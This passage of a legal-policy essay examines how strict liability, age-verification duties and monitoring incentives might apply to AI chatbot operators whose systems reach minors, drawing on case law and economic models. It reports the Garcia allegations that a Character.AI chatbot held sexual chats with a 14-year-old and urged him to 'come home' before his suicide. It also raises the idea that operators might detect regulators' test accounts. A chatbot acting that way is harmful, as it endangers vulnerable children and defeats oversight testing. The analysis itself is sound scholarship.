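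In its ability to learn a minor's age, a chatbot operator seems more like the person who meets the minor. The court justified strictness on the ground that this person had the opportunity to ask. The operator in the opening example had that opportunity for weeks, although nobody at the company saw the girl's face and it is easier to type a false age than to tell one to a shopkeeper.

The operator is harder to classify when it comes to content. Smith sold books that other people had written, whereas the operator's own system composes the messages, and someone at the company chose the model and its settings. But no employee read the messages before they were sent, so the company knew no more about them than Smith knew about his novel. Together, the two decisions give a legislature more room to be strict about a user's age than about the output. A developer that only rents its model to the operator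 is closer to the video distributor, since it normally has no way to ask the girl anything.

### Producers who say the performer fooled them

Film producers meet their performers, so their cases show how strict a law on age can be when speech is involved. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, decided the best-known case. In 1984 a talent agent hired Traci Lords, who was 16, for a sexually explicit film. The film was not obscene, so the First Amendment would have protected it if an adult had played her role. Prosecutors charged the agent and the film's two producers under a federal law that carried up to ten years in prison for each count. Congress had removed the word "knowingly" from the bill because the Justice Department warned that it might require prosecutors to prove that a producer knew the child's age.

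The producers wanted to show the jury that Lords had deceived the whole industry. According to their lawyers, she used California photo identification and had already appeared in *Penthouse*, whose age checks the industry trusted. No one suggested that she was a minor until two years after the film.

By two votes to one, the Ninth Circuit held that the First Amendment entitled film producers to a mistake-of-age defence. The court reasoned that the performer's age determined whether the Constitution protected a film, and that a producer who could never be certain of that age would avoid hiring any adult who looked young. But the court made the defence narrow. A producer must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that he did not know the performer was under 18 and could not reasonably have learned it. That is a heavier burden than Canada's due diligence defence imposes. The court also said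 that Congress could punish producers who were merely negligent about age.

Judge Beezer, dissenting, thought *Smith* was irrelevant. He reasoned that obscenity is a matter of judgement, so a cautious seller will avoid even lawful books that might be found obscene. A performer's age, however, is a fact that a producer can check by requesting a certified copy of her birth certificate from her birthplace. The majority replied that this works only if the producer knows her real name. The same disagreement could arise today over online age assurance, because a genuine identity card proves a user's age only if it belongs to that user.

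Other appeals courts have sided with Beezer. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2018), opposing Supreme Court review, listed six that had refused the defence since *X-Citement Video*. Those courts relied largely on a remark in that case that it "makes sense to impose the risk of error on producers", who can check a performer's age more conveniently than a distributor can. The department also argued that the strict rule would lead producers to verify ages rather than give up lawful films, because checking was easy and a separate law already required it. The Ninth Circuit has kept the defence, which still appears in its model jury instruction, *Sexual Exploitation of Child*.

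The disagreement continued in August 2026, when the Eighth Circuit's *United States v. Richard Kucera* (2026) upheld a 25-year sentence. Kucera had paid two girls for sex and for pornographic images. He said that the girls and his co-defendant had told him the girls were adults. The court rejected this defence because its precedent barred it. Judge Kelly agreed that the precedent was binding, but wrote that she would otherwise have asked for arguments on the defence, since this could be one of the rare cases in which a defendant had acted reasonably in checking their ages.

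Legislators drafting AI laws may be tempted to copy the statute behind another charge against Kucera. The federal law on sex trafficking normally requires proof that the defendant knew or recklessly disregarded the victim's age, but drops that requirement if he had "a reasonable opportunity to observe" her, so it is strict only for people who were in a position to find out. The Eighth Circuit rejected Kucera's complaint that the phrase was too vague. That ruling is easy to accept when two people have met in person, but how the phrase applies to a chatbot would be disputed. A company that offers video calls can observe its users in the ordinary sense, but it is unclear whether weeks of typed messages about homework and teachers would count as an opportunity to observe.

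AI companies should not assume that the Ninth Circuit's view would protect them, but legislators should also be wary of relying on the majority view. In the producers' cases, making the images harms a real child, whatever anyone later does with them, and Beezer compared the law to a ban on child labour. Any harm from a sexual message to the girl in the example comes from what she reads. That makes the message closer to speech and to *Ginsberg*, where the seller had a defence.

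### Texas asks for proof of age

In 2023 Texas passed H.B. 1181, which applies *Ginsberg*'s idea to pornographic websites. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law by six votes to three in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025). It covers companies that knowingly and intentionally publish material on a website if more than a third of that material is sexual and harmful to minors. Sexual material meets this definition if it appeals to a prurient interest, is patently offensive for minors and lacks serious value for them. The companies must use reasonable methods to verify that visitors are at least 18, such as checking government-issued identification or transaction records.

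If a company knowingly violates the law, the Texas attorney general can sue for up to $10,000 a day, plus up to $250,000 if minors saw the material as a result. A site that ignored the law for 30 days and let children in could therefore owe $550,000. These civil penalties punish a failure to check ages. A site that carries out a proper check apparently complies even if a 15-year-old gets past it, so the law does not require companies to keep every child out.

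Each court applied a different test. The trial judge used strict scrutiny, under which a law must be the least restrictive means of achieving a compelling interest, and blocked the age checks. The appeals court asked only whether the law had a rational basis. The U.S. Supreme Court chose intermediate scrutiny, which a law passes if it advances an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. It reasoned that minors have no right to this material and that asking for proof of age is an ordinary way to keep it from them, as with alcohol and firearms. It considered any burden on adults incidental. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025) points out that the Court had been more demanding in 2004, when it found that a federal law with a similar aim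 was probably unconstitutional.

Kagan (2025), dissenting in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton*, accepted that states have a compelling interest in shielding children from pornography and that children have no right to see it. She objected that the law made it harder for adults to see lawful speech because of its content, which ordinarily calls for strict scrutiny. "Case closed," she wrote, in a passage that Howe (2025) quotes in *Court allows Texas' law on age-verification for pornography sites*. She acknowledged that the Texas law might survive even strict scrutiny. None of the nine justices doubted that a state may try to keep pornography from children, but they disagreed about how closely courts should examine the burden on adults.

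An erotic role-play service is an obvious candidate for a similar duty, although the one-third threshold would need rewriting because a chatbot's replies, unlike a website's pages, cannot be counted before users ask for them. A homework helper would presumably fall far below any threshold. *Paxton* may not extend much beyond pornography. The *Harvard Law Review*'s *Constitutional Law Leading Case* predicts that it will have limited impact, because no other kind of content is protected for adults but unprotected for minors. New York's bill would require an age check before any companion chatbot talks to a user. Such a duty would need further justification, because most of what companions write is not sexual.

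### Is a chatbot's output speech?

These limits apply to AI companies only if the First Amendment covers chatbot output, and a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida was not ready to say that it does. She was ruling on the defendants' motion to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), a wrongful death suit over Character.AI, so she had to treat the allegations as true. Megan Garcia alleged that her son Sewell began using the app at 14, became attached to chatbots playing characters from *Game of Thrones*, and killed himself in February 2024 moments after one of them asked him to "come home".

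In her order of May 21, 2025, Judge Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech. But it still had to show that the output was speech, and she thought it had compared the app to video games and social media without explaining how they were alike. In her view, speech has to express something, and she quoted Justice Barrett, who had asked in a 2024 social media case whether any human being has made an expressive choice about what to exclude if a platform tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts. Judge Conway postponed the question, writing that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage". Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* draws attention to those last three words.

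The order also distinguished the app from its content, which matters for strict product liability. Florida courts generally do not treat ideas or words as products, but they can treat an app as one. The judge let the product claims proceed so far as they arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The alleged defects included the lack of any age check, the lack of a way to report problems, the characters' human mannerisms and users' inability to exclude indecent content. The sexual conversations and the remarks about suicide were content, but she reasoned that the harmful conversations had been possible only because of the alleged defects.

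Some of Garcia's other claims did depend on the defendant's state of mind. One relied on a Florida crime that requires the offender to have intentionally simulated sexual activity and to have known, or had reason to know, that a child under 16 was watching. Another accused Google of aiding and abetting the company, a claim that requires actual knowledge. The judge let both go ahead and held that Google's internal research into the dangers of its own earlier model could support a finding that it knew.

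The case later settled, according to Barthold's *AI + 1A* (2026), so it will not produce a final answer. Barthold, who works for the think tank TechFreedom, considers the order badly wrong. He argues that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source. The U.S. Supreme Court protected a man's right to receive communist propaganda from China, and Barthold sees no reason to treat a chatbot's answer differently. He also argues that AI companies exercise editorial control, as a newspaper editor does, when they choose training data and set guardrails. He cites *Smith* against the reply that users are entitled only to whatever remains after the state has regulated the company, because, he says, a state that pressures an intermediary to censor itself is censoring the public.

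In *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, Tone (2026) argues specifically against civil liability. Tone writes for FIRE, a free speech organisation, and cites a tracker that counts nearly 100 liability suits against AI developers. His main precedent is a case in which the Ninth Circuit refused to hold an encyclopedia's publisher liable after two foragers ate mushrooms the book had identified as safe and needed liver transplants. On this view, a mistake in a book's text does not make the book a defective product, though a physical hazard, such as exploding when opened, would. Courts took the same approach when a mother blamed *Dungeons & Dragons* for her son's suicide.

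The First Amendment limits civil liability as well as criminal punishment. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), as Tone explains, the U.S. Supreme Court held that awarding damages for speech is an exercise of state power and can frighten speakers into silence. A legislature therefore cannot avoid the problem in *Smith* simply by replacing a jail sentence with a large award of damages.

Garcia's lawyers countered that speech which furthers harmful conduct is not protected, and that age checks, monthly fees and filters for obscene material are not speech, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*. Their point about age checks is hard to rebut, because a company does not express an idea by deciding not to ask users their age.

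Tone's precedents also fit poorly when the user is a child. In one, a Pennsylvania case, a man taunted a visitor into jumping into a water-filled trench, where the visitor drowned. The court found no duty of care, because an adult in full possession of his faculties can judge for himself what to do with other people's words. That is much less certain of a distressed 14-year-old. A chatbot also differs from an encyclopedia, which gives every reader the same text, because it answers a particular person who may have just described her plans. Tone concedes that this difference raises harder questions, especially where a system coaches a user through a harmful act.

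Barthold is probably right that courts will protect much AI output. Someone who asks a chatbot about the causes of a war has an interest in reading the answer that does not depend on who or what wrote it. But Barthold reads too much into *Smith*, which struck down a law with no mental element and deliberately left room for a duty to investigate. *Smith* does not prevent a state from punishing a company that knew what its system was telling children.

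Whether AI output is speech matters less for sexual messages to minors than the two sides suggest. The First Amendment does not protect the output if it is not speech, and even if it is, a state can still keep the sexual part from children under *Ginsberg* and *Paxton*, provided the law leaves adults reasonable access. The dispute matters far more for conversations about sadness, drugs or suicide, which states have no general power to forbid to minors.

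### Strict about what?

The safest rule is a duty to check ages before giving access to sexual material, with liability for failing to do so. A legislature could go somewhat further and make a company liable for sexual chat with a minor, without proof that anyone knew her age, unless the company proves that it made a reasonable check. *Ginsberg* comes close to approving that. Removing the defence would be riskier. Most appeals courts have allowed its removal for people who film children, but a company that could be liable however carefully it checked ages would have good reason to withdraw lawful material from adults as well.

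Strict liability for a chatbot app's design, which product liability bills would impose, depends on the line *Garcia* drew between design and content, and that line is blurry. When a family sued Netflix over a series about a teenager's suicide, they blamed the recommendation algorithm, but Tone reports that the court answered, "Without the content, there would be no claim". The same is true of many chatbot suits, since a missing age check does harm only if the service has content that is harmful to minors. A more practical test is whether the company could fix the defect without changing what an adult can read. Adding an age check, a way to report problems or a setting that excludes sexual content would meet that test. The human mannerisms in *Garcia* are a harder case, because having a character say "Uhm" is a stylistic choice of the kind novelists make.

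Strict liability is weakest when it applies to lawful content, especially in criminal law. A statute could make an operator liable whenever a conversation left a teenager worse off, regardless of what the operator knew or how carefully it had tested its system. In the *Dungeons & Dragons* case, the appeals court feared that the only sure way to keep the game from a fragile player was to stop selling it. Similarly, an operator under this statute could be sure of avoiding liability only by refusing to discuss anything painful with anyone who might be under 18, including a girl who wanted to talk about her grandmother's death.

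## Food, alcohol and tobacco: businesses punished without fault

Since the mid-nineteenth century, the law has punished businesses without proof of fault for selling bad food, breaking liquor laws and polluting rivers. Lawyers call these public welfare offences. They fit an AI company better than statutory rape does, because the usual defendant is a business that deals with thousands of strangers and knows that something will occasionally go wrong. The Supreme Court of Canada explains in *Sault Ste. Marie* that British judges created the category to spare prosecutors from proving a guilty mind in petty cases. A typical fine used to be $20 or $25.

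### Managers who could have prevented the harm

Joseph Dotterweich ran a company that bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. Prosecutors charged him and the company with shipping mislabelled and adulterated drugs. The jury could not reach a verdict on the company but convicted Dotterweich, although nobody claimed that he knew of the shipments.

Justice Frankfurter (1943), writing for a bare majority of the U.S. Supreme Court in *United States v. Dotterweich*, upheld a manager's conviction under the federal food and drug law. He accepted that the law could be hard on a person who had no idea that anything was wrong. But he reasoned that the hardship had to fall on someone, and that Congress chose people who at least had "the opportunity of informing themselves" over customers who could not protect themselves. He declined to say which employees bear this responsibility,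 leaving that to prosecutors, judges and juries. The dissenters replied that guilt is personal, and that Congress must speak clearly before a court convicts a manager for something he neither did nor knew about.

John Park was president of Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. In 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about rodents in the Philadelphia warehouse. Late in 1971 its inspectors found rodents in the Baltimore warehouse too. When they returned the following March, conditions had improved, but some of the food was still contaminated. Park had consulted his vice president for legal affairs, who told him that the Baltimore manager was dealing with the problem. He testified that he did not believe he could have done anything more constructive. The jury convicted him on five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each.

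In *United States v. Park* (1975), six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Park's conviction. Prosecutors had to prove that his position gave him the authority and responsibility to prevent the violation or promptly correct it, and that he failed to do so. His job title alone was not enough, but they did not have to prove that he knew of the violation or took part in it. The majority held that executives in his position must look for violations and fix them, and above all must set up measures to prevent them.

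An executive can defend himself by claiming he was "powerless" to prevent or correct the violation, since the law does not require the objectively impossible. He must offer some evidence of this, and the prosecutor must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that he did have the power. The defence is narrower than Canada's due diligence defence, because an executive who took reasonable care may still have had the power to do more. Park was poorly placed to use it, because the letter about Philadelphia had warned him that he could not rely on his subordinates to keep the warehouses clean. In a footnote, the U.S. Supreme Court assumed for the sake of argument that a president could not control daily conditions in 874 shops, but said he might still prevent elementary violations in 16 warehouses.

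A similar distinction would suit chatbots. An executive cannot control every conversation in a service with millions of users, but can decide whether the service checks ages, whether it offers a romantic mode and who has to act when it fails a safety test.

The strictness of the rule in *Park* is debatable. Justice Stewart, dissenting with two others, thought the majority had described a negligence standard, under which the executive owes a duty of care and the jury may infer from the state of the food that he breached it. He agreed with that standard but objected that the trial judge had never explained it to the jurors, and had in effect told them to find Park guilty if they concluded that he was guilty.

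Stewart's reading became important when a judge sent two executives to prison. Jack DeCoster owned Quality Egg, an Iowa company with five million laying hens, and his son Peter helped him run it. Federal health officials estimated that contaminated eggs gave about 56,000 Americans salmonella in 2010, and investigators traced the outbreak to the company. Both men pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour. Each received three months in prison and a $100,000 fine, although the judge found no evidence that they had known the eggs were infected. Tests of their hens and barns, however, had been coming back positive since 2006, and increasingly often. Apart from one sample in April 2009, the company did not test its eggs until federal rules required it in July 2010.

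Judge Murphy (2016), in *United States of America v. Austin DeCoster*, wrote for a divided appeals court that upheld the sentences, relying on a finding that the men had been negligent. She wrote that a legislature may drop the mental element from a public welfare offence if the penalty is relatively small and a conviction does not gravely damage the defendant's reputation, and that a misdemeanour carrying up to a year in prison met that test. Judge Gruender, in *United States v. Austin DeCoster*, cast the deciding vote. He agreed with the dissenter that imprisoning executives solely for other people's violations would raise serious constitutional concerns, but thought this case did not, because the men had been found negligent.

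A legislature that wanted to copy the food law for AI executives should therefore keep the offence a misdemeanour and expect trouble if it seeks prison for an executive who was not even careless. It should also name the offence carefully. People recover from a conviction for keeping food in a dirty warehouse, but a conviction for sexually exploiting a child would probably ruin an executive even if the sentence were short, and so might fail Murphy's test.

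### A powerful law that prosecutors seldom use

*Eighteen Cases in Forty Years*, a Marler Blog post by a lawyer who sues food companies for people they have made ill, lists only 18 American food prosecutions since the late 1980s. Twelve people served time in federal prison. The lawyer is an interested party and wants more prosecutions, but his list is detailed, and it does not suggest that penalties increase with the harm done. Contaminated melons from Jensen Farms killed 33 people, and the two brothers who owned it got probation. Family Dollar, whose warehouse was full of rats, paid $41.675 million although nobody reported falling ill. He thinks the most important factor is whether a prosecutor can prove that somebody lied.

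This is partly because the statute makes shipping contaminated food a misdemeanour regardless of what the defendant knew or intended, but a felony if the defendant meant to defraud or mislead. A jury convicted Stewart Parnell, who ran the Peanut Corporation of America, and his brother Michael, a broker, because they had emailed each other about shipping products they knew had tested positive. Stewart received 28 years and Michael 20. So even a strict law can leave a company better off not knowing. In 2001 Sara Lee paid a $200,000 criminal fine over meat that killed at least 15 people. According to Marler Blog, a government inspector said plant managers had stopped testing once the results started coming back positive, yet the prosecutor said there was no evidence that the company knew.

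In *Executive Order 14294*, Trump (2025) declared strict liability offences "generally disfavored" and told agencies to consider civil enforcement instead. In response, the health department (HHS, 2026) listed 14 FDA regulations that carry criminal penalties, seven of them with strict liability, and promised to evaluate alternatives where appropriate. The order covers crimes created by federal regulations and does not bind Congress or the states. A state legislature could therefore still create a public welfare offence for chatbots, but it could not count on support from federal prosecutors.

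### Does a stricter rule produce more care?

The usual argument for absolute liability is that businesses will take more care if they know that no excuse will work. The Supreme Court of Canada found no evidence for this in 1978. It questioned whether a person who already takes every reasonable precaution would take more, knowing that doing so would be no defence. It was also unpersuaded that letting defendants prove they took care would clog the courts, because judges hear the same evidence anyway at sentencing. For these reasons, it chose the due diligence defence described earlier.

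Canadian courts had already applied similar reasoning to facts that a business might prefer not to discover. A fishing company with more than 60,000 pounds of lobsters on its premises, some of them below the legal size, argued that it did not know about the small ones. The judges upheld the charge because staff handled the lobsters while packing them, and some responsible employee could easily have noticed. In a British Columbia case about selling liquor to a man on a list of banned drinkers, the seller had to prove not only that he was unaware the man was listed, but also that he had made honest and reasonable efforts to use the official information about who was on the list.

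An operator that does not know which of its users are too young resembles the fishing company. Under the Canadian approach, its ignorance would be no defence if a reasonable check of its own data would have identified those users, but it could still avoid liability if it had run that check properly.

### Selling alcohol and tobacco to the young

Legislatures have taken a fairly consistent approach to shopkeepers who sell age-restricted goods to minors. The prosecutor or regulator does not have to prove that the seller knew the customer was too young, but a seller who checked identification properly has a defence.

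In England and Wales, the Licensing Act 2003 makes it an offence to sell alcohol to anyone under 18. The seller has a defence if he believed the customer was 18 or over and either took all reasonable steps to establish her age or could not reasonably have suspected from her appearance that she was younger. Asking for proof of age counts as all reasonable steps if the proof would have convinced a reasonable person. An employer charged because of an assistant's sale can plead due diligence. The fine is unlimited. If a shop makes two such sales within three months, a court can also suspend its licence to sell alcohol for up to three months.

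California makes it a misdemeanour to sell alcohol to anyone under 21. A licensed seller has a defence if he asked for, saw and relied on official identification. For many shops, the risk of losing their licence matters more than the criminal case, because the state can revoke the licence after a third violation within three years.

Federal tobacco law relies on civil penalties against retailers. Shops may not sell to anyone under 21 and must check photo identification for every customer under 30. When Congress gave the FDA power over tobacco in 2009, it set fines that rise with repeated violations. A retailer that trains its staff gets a warning for the first violation, a $250 fine for a second within a year, and up the scale to $10,000 for a sixth within four years, with later adjustments for inflation. A retailer without a training programme pays $250 the first time. Congress also told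 the agency not to count a sale as a violation if the retailer relied in good faith on a false identity card and had taken effective precautions, such as adopting a written policy and instructing staff.

The Wisconsin court refused to consider Todd Jadowski's evidence about a false identity card when he was charged with having sex with a child. That evidence would have helped him if he had been charged with selling her cigarettes instead. Legislatures may regard sex with a child as worse than selling her tobacco. They also want shops to stay open and check identification, and a shop has less reason to check if checking gives it no protection. Operators of lawful chatbots are in a similar position to these shops.

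### What test buyers found

Nearly every American state already banned tobacco sales to minors when Congress passed the Synar amendment in 1992. The amendment required states to inspect random samples of shops every year without warning, normally by sending teenagers to try to buy cigarettes. A state that let the violation rate stay above 20 percent could lose up to 40 percent of a large federal grant for preventing and treating addiction. The national average violation rate fell from 40.1 percent in 1997 to 8.5 percent in 2011.

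The fall was large, but other things changed in those years, including cigarette prices and public attitudes to smoking. The figures are also a poor measure of how easily determined teenagers can buy tobacco, because test buyers generally do not show false identification, whereas a real customer might.

Nancy Rigotti and colleagues published a better test in 1997. They followed six Massachusetts communities for two years. The same state ban applied in all six, but only three actively enforced it. At the start, 32 percent of shops refused to sell tobacco to underage test buyers. By the end, 82 percent refused in the enforcing communities, compared with 45 percent in the others. This is fairly good evidence that enforcement made more shops comply than the ban alone did. But teenagers in the enforcing communities found it only slightly harder to buy tobacco, and they did not smoke less. They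 could still buy from the shops that sold to minors, or ask an older friend.

The effect of an inspection also fades. Alexander Wagenaar and colleagues studied alcohol sales in 20 Midwestern cities and reported in 2005 that a police check made a business 17 percent less likely to sell to young-looking buyers. Within three months, the effect had disappeared in shops and shrunk by about half in bars and restaurants.

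Online sellers did much worse. In a 2012 study, Rebecca Williams and Kurt Ribisl had buyers aged 18 to 20 place 100 orders for alcohol. The buyers received 45, and sellers rejected only 28 because of age. In a 2015 study of electronic cigarettes, Williams and colleagues had 14- to 17-year-olds in North Carolina place 98 orders. The buyers received 75, and sellers rejected only five because of age, even though state law required them to check buyers' ages against official records.

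None of these studies compared a strict rule with one that required proof of fault. Sellers in Massachusetts and North Carolina broke the law freely when they had little reason to expect an inspection, so strict liability alone was not enough, though it may have helped. A regulator can fine a shop on the evidence of one test purchase only because it does not have to prove what the sales assistant was thinking. The most reasonable reading is that strict liability makes it easier to penalize violations found by inspections, and that the inspections are the main reason sellers comply.

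### From the shop counter to the chatbot

Test purchases should work well for chatbots too. A regulator could open accounts posing as a 13-year-old, follow a script and save the replies, without involving a real child. It could repeat the test every week, which matters if the effect of a test fades as quickly as it did in Wagenaar's shops.

A regulator would need far more tests for a chatbot than for a shop, though. A shop that sells to 40 percent of underage buyers has a 78 percent chance of failing at least one of three visits. If a chatbot sent an unlawful message in one of every 1,000 conversations with a minor, a regulator that held 100 test conversations would have about a 90 percent chance of finding nothing. It would need about 3,000 conversations to reduce that chance to 5 percent. The operator might also learn to recognise the test accounts and treat them with special care, as a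 shopkeeper might with a familiar test buyer.

Inspections of shops look only for sales to minors, because nobody fines an assistant for refusing to serve an adult. In *Reconceptualizing Age Assurance as a Sociotechnical Problem*, Ma, Dumaru and colleagues (2026) reviewed 85 publications on age assurance for children. They found that studies of regulated products rely on compliance audits, and that researchers rarely identify who is responsible when a check wrongly shuts out a young user. A chatbot regulator could easily test with adult accounts as well as teenage ones and publish both error rates, which would reveal an operator that passed its inspections by refusing everybody.

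Fines per violation need more adjustment. Tobacco fines rise with each violation on the assumption that violations happen one at a time and the retailer can improve between them. A faulty chatbot update could cause 10,000 violations in an afternoon, and the operator would reach the highest fine before anyone noticed. At $250 a conversation, it would owe $2.5 million, which might be too little for a large company and enough to bankrupt a small one. Counting failed inspections, or days the fault continued, would still make penalties grow when a company does not improve.

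The food law also offers a way to divide responsibility between developer and operator. A seller escapes its penalties if he received the goods in good faith and holds a signed guaranty from his supplier that they are not adulterated. An operator could similarly rely on a developer's signed assurance that a model had passed specified tests with simulated minors. But operators complicate this by changing the models they rent. Frankfurter left open what happens when a company repacks a manufacturer's drugs and makes its own claims on the label, and a companion app that gives a rented model a flirtatious personality raises much the same problem.

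Rules that assume a face-to-face sale transfer least well to chatbots. A shop assistant sees the customer, and the English defence depends partly on how old the customer looks. A chatbot operator needs another source of information about age, and the law has to specify which sources are good enough.

A shop assistant selling beer knows what is in the bottle, and beer is the same product whoever buys it, so alcohol laws need to be strict only about age. A chatbot operator may not know what a reply contains. Contaminated food is the closer comparison, because the seller of infected eggs does not know that they are infected either. But a laboratory can establish whether an egg contains salmonella, whereas two careful people can read the same conversation with an unhappy teenager and disagree about whether the chatbot encouraged her to hurt herself or merely let her talk. An operator would have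 to guess which of them the court would believe.

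## How liability rules affect what an operator tries to find out

An operator can choose how much to learn about its users, and some liability rules make it less expensive to know less. The operator can check users' ages or accept the birth dates they type, and it can search their conversations for signs of trouble or leave them unread.

A hypothetical chatbot operator has 1,000,000 users, of whom 50,000 are minors. The expected harm to each unprotected minor is $40 a year, or $2 million in total, though most would be unharmed and a few would suffer badly. Checking every user's age would cost $1 million a year and identify 45,000 of the minors. Moving them to a safer version of the service would prevent 90 percent of the harm, or $1.8 million, so society is better off if the operator checks.

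### Four rules compared

Suppose at first that all the harm is discovered and a liable operator pays for exactly the harm done. The table shows the operator's yearly cost, which is the cost of the check plus any damages it owes.

| Rule | Cost without the check | Cost with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Liability only with actual knowledge | $0 | $1 million |
| Negligence | $2 million | $1 million |
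| Strict liability | $2 million | $1.2 million |
| Strict liability with a verification defence | $2 million | $1 million |

Under the knowledge rule, the operator owes nothing as long as it doesn't know which users are minors, so it skips the check. Checking would cost $1 million, and if the operator identified 45,000 minors and left them unprotected, it would also owe $1.8 million. It might refuse even a free check if protecting those minors meant losing revenue. COPPA, the federal law on children's online privacy, applies a version of this rule to services aimed at a general audience.

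Under strict liability, the operator checks. It pays $1 million for the check and $200,000 for the harm the check doesn't prevent. This is $800,000 less than it would pay without checking, and society saves the same amount.

Negligence gives the same result if the court decides that reasonable care includes the check. A court that weighs costs against benefits should decide that here. Skipping the check would also be harder to defend once competitors had adopted one because, according to Lawfare, courts treat a failure to follow industry standards and customs as strong evidence of negligence. An operator that does check owes nothing for the remaining $200,000 of harm, and the families bear that loss.

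A negligence rule can also make operators check too much, because careful operators owe nothing. Suppose the check cost $1.9 million, more than the harm it prevents, but a court mistakenly required it. The operator would pay $1.9 million to avoid owing $2 million. A strictly liable operator would skip the check, because it would still owe $200,000 after checking.

The verification defence produces the same figures as negligence, but the legislature or a regulator decides in advance which checks are good enough. A New York law signed on October 28, 2026 takes a related approach. It bars operators from offering features it lists as "unsafe" to minors or to anyone whose age they have not checked, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026).

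How much harm this defence prevents depends on which methods it accepts. Suppose the approved list included one that cost $100,000 and prevented just 10 percent of the harm. The operator would choose it and owe no damages, although $1.8 million of harm would remain. Under plain strict liability, it would choose the better check, because its total cost, including damages, would be $1.2 million instead of $1.9 million. The defence also removes the reason to do anything further. If reviewing doubtful accounts cost $50,000 and prevented half of the remaining harm, a strictly liable operator would do it, but an operator with a complete defence would not.

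### Finding out how big the problem is

An operator may not know how many minors use its system. Suppose it thinks 50,000 and 5,000 are equally likely, and a survey would show which is right. The harm would be $2 million with 50,000 minors and $200,000 with 5,000, for an average of $1.1 million. Without the survey, a $1 million check is not worth buying, because it would prevent an average of $990,000 in harm. With the survey, the operator can buy the check if there are 50,000 minors and skip it if there are 5,000, which lowers the average combined cost of harm and checking to $700,000. The survey is therefore worth up to $400,000 to society.

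A strictly liable operator makes the same calculation, because it bears all of those costs. Shavell analysed this kind of decision in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992). *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) summarises his finding that strict liability leads people to obtain the right amount of information and take the right amount of care, while the effect of negligence depends on the details of the rule.

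If a court asks only whether the operator acted reasonably on what it knew, an operator that never did the survey wins, since it was reasonable not to buy a $1 million check to prevent $990,000 of expected harm. Doing the survey would give it an even chance of having to buy the check, an average loss of $500,000. If the court also asks whether it was careless not to do the survey, the operator no longer gains by skipping it. A legislature that chooses negligence for chatbots should therefore say that reasonable care includes finding out roughly how many minors use the service.

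Even under strict liability, insurance can weaken a company's incentive to investigate its risks. Bajtelsmit and Thistle find that an insured company may prefer not to know its risk even when the information is free. An uninformed company can buy insurance at a price based on the average risk. If it investigates, it may learn that its risk is low and pay less, or that its risk is high and pay more. A risk-averse company may dislike that gamble enough not to investigate, even though the information would help it choose the right precautions. The gamble probably matters more to a small operator than to one that can easily absorb a higher premium.

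### When most harm never comes to light

In practice, not all harm comes to light. Teenagers hide conversations from their parents, and parents who do find them may be unable to show that the chatbot caused any harm. Suppose that victims or the state can prove only 20 percent of the harm. Strict liability then costs the operator $400,000 without the check and $1.04 million with it, so the operator doesn't check. Negligence and the verification defence also fail to make the operator check, because skipping the check costs $400,000 and doing it costs $1 million. In a criminal case, the provable share would usually be even smaller because the standard of proof is higher.

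For age checks, a fairly simple answer is to penalise operators for not having them. An inspector can discover a missing check by opening an account, without having to find an injured child. Texas's law on pornographic websites allows penalties of up to $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which would easily persuade an operator in this example to spend $1 million.

Monitoring conversations is a harder case because it produces evidence. Suppose monitoring costs $300,000 and halves the harm, but its records raise the provable share from 20 to 60 percent. Without an age check, the operator's liability would rise from $400,000 to $600,000, and the cost of monitoring would bring its total to $900,000. The operator therefore doesn't monitor, even though monitoring would prevent $1 million of harm and leave society $700,000 better off after its cost.

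The law professor Jennifer Arlen identified this problem in companies whose employees commit crimes (Arlen, 1994, *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*). *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) illustrates it with a company that is strictly liable for its employees' wrongs. Without monitoring, five employees break the law and the authorities have a one-in-five chance of detecting each wrong, so the company expects to pay one fine. With monitoring, only three break the law, but the chance of detection rises to one in two. The company then expects to pay one and a half fines plus the cost of monitoring, so monitoring isn't worthwhile whatever the size of the fine.

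The Sara Lee plant described earlier, where managers reportedly stopped testing once the results came back positive, looks like a real instance of this. A brokerage that decides not to record its salesmen's phone calls, an example from Arlen and Kraakman, might be another.

They distinguish measures that prevent wrongdoing from measures that help detect and punish it. For prevention, they generally favour strict liability, because a company knows better than a court which precautions suit its business. For detection, they favour a duty to monitor, with reduced or no liability for companies that fulfil it. An age check is mainly preventive, though it also leaves records. Reading conversations both prevents harm and reveals it.

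Arlen and Kraakman worry that under strict liability employees will not believe a company's threats to monitor them, threats that might otherwise make them behave better. This part of their argument does not apply to chatbots, because an operator can't deter software by threatening to monitor it. Monitoring a chatbot protects children only if someone acts on the results, for example by repairing a filter or intervening in a conversation. The problem of evidence does apply, and may be worse, because an operator that searches its conversations creates a written list of its own failures.

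Some recent economic work on online platforms is more favorable to liability. In *Holding Platforms Liable*, Hua and Spier (2024) model a platform that connects users with outside firms and can audit those firms and block harmful ones. When the harmful firms cannot pay for the harm they do, making the platform liable gives it a reason to audit. A developer that rents its AI model to small companion apps is in a similar position. But Hua and Spier assume that a harmed user collects the same damages whether or not the platform has audited, so auditing never creates evidence against the platform. Their result is therefore useful for understanding how liability affects the vetting of customers before they get access, but much less so for understanding how it affects the search for harm that has already happened.

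### What would make monitoring worthwhile

The next table applies several remedies to the same operator, still under strict liability and with no age check. Unless otherwise noted, 20 percent of the harm is provable without monitoring and 60 percent with it.

| Arrangement | Cost without monitoring | Cost with monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | $0.4 million | $0.9 million |
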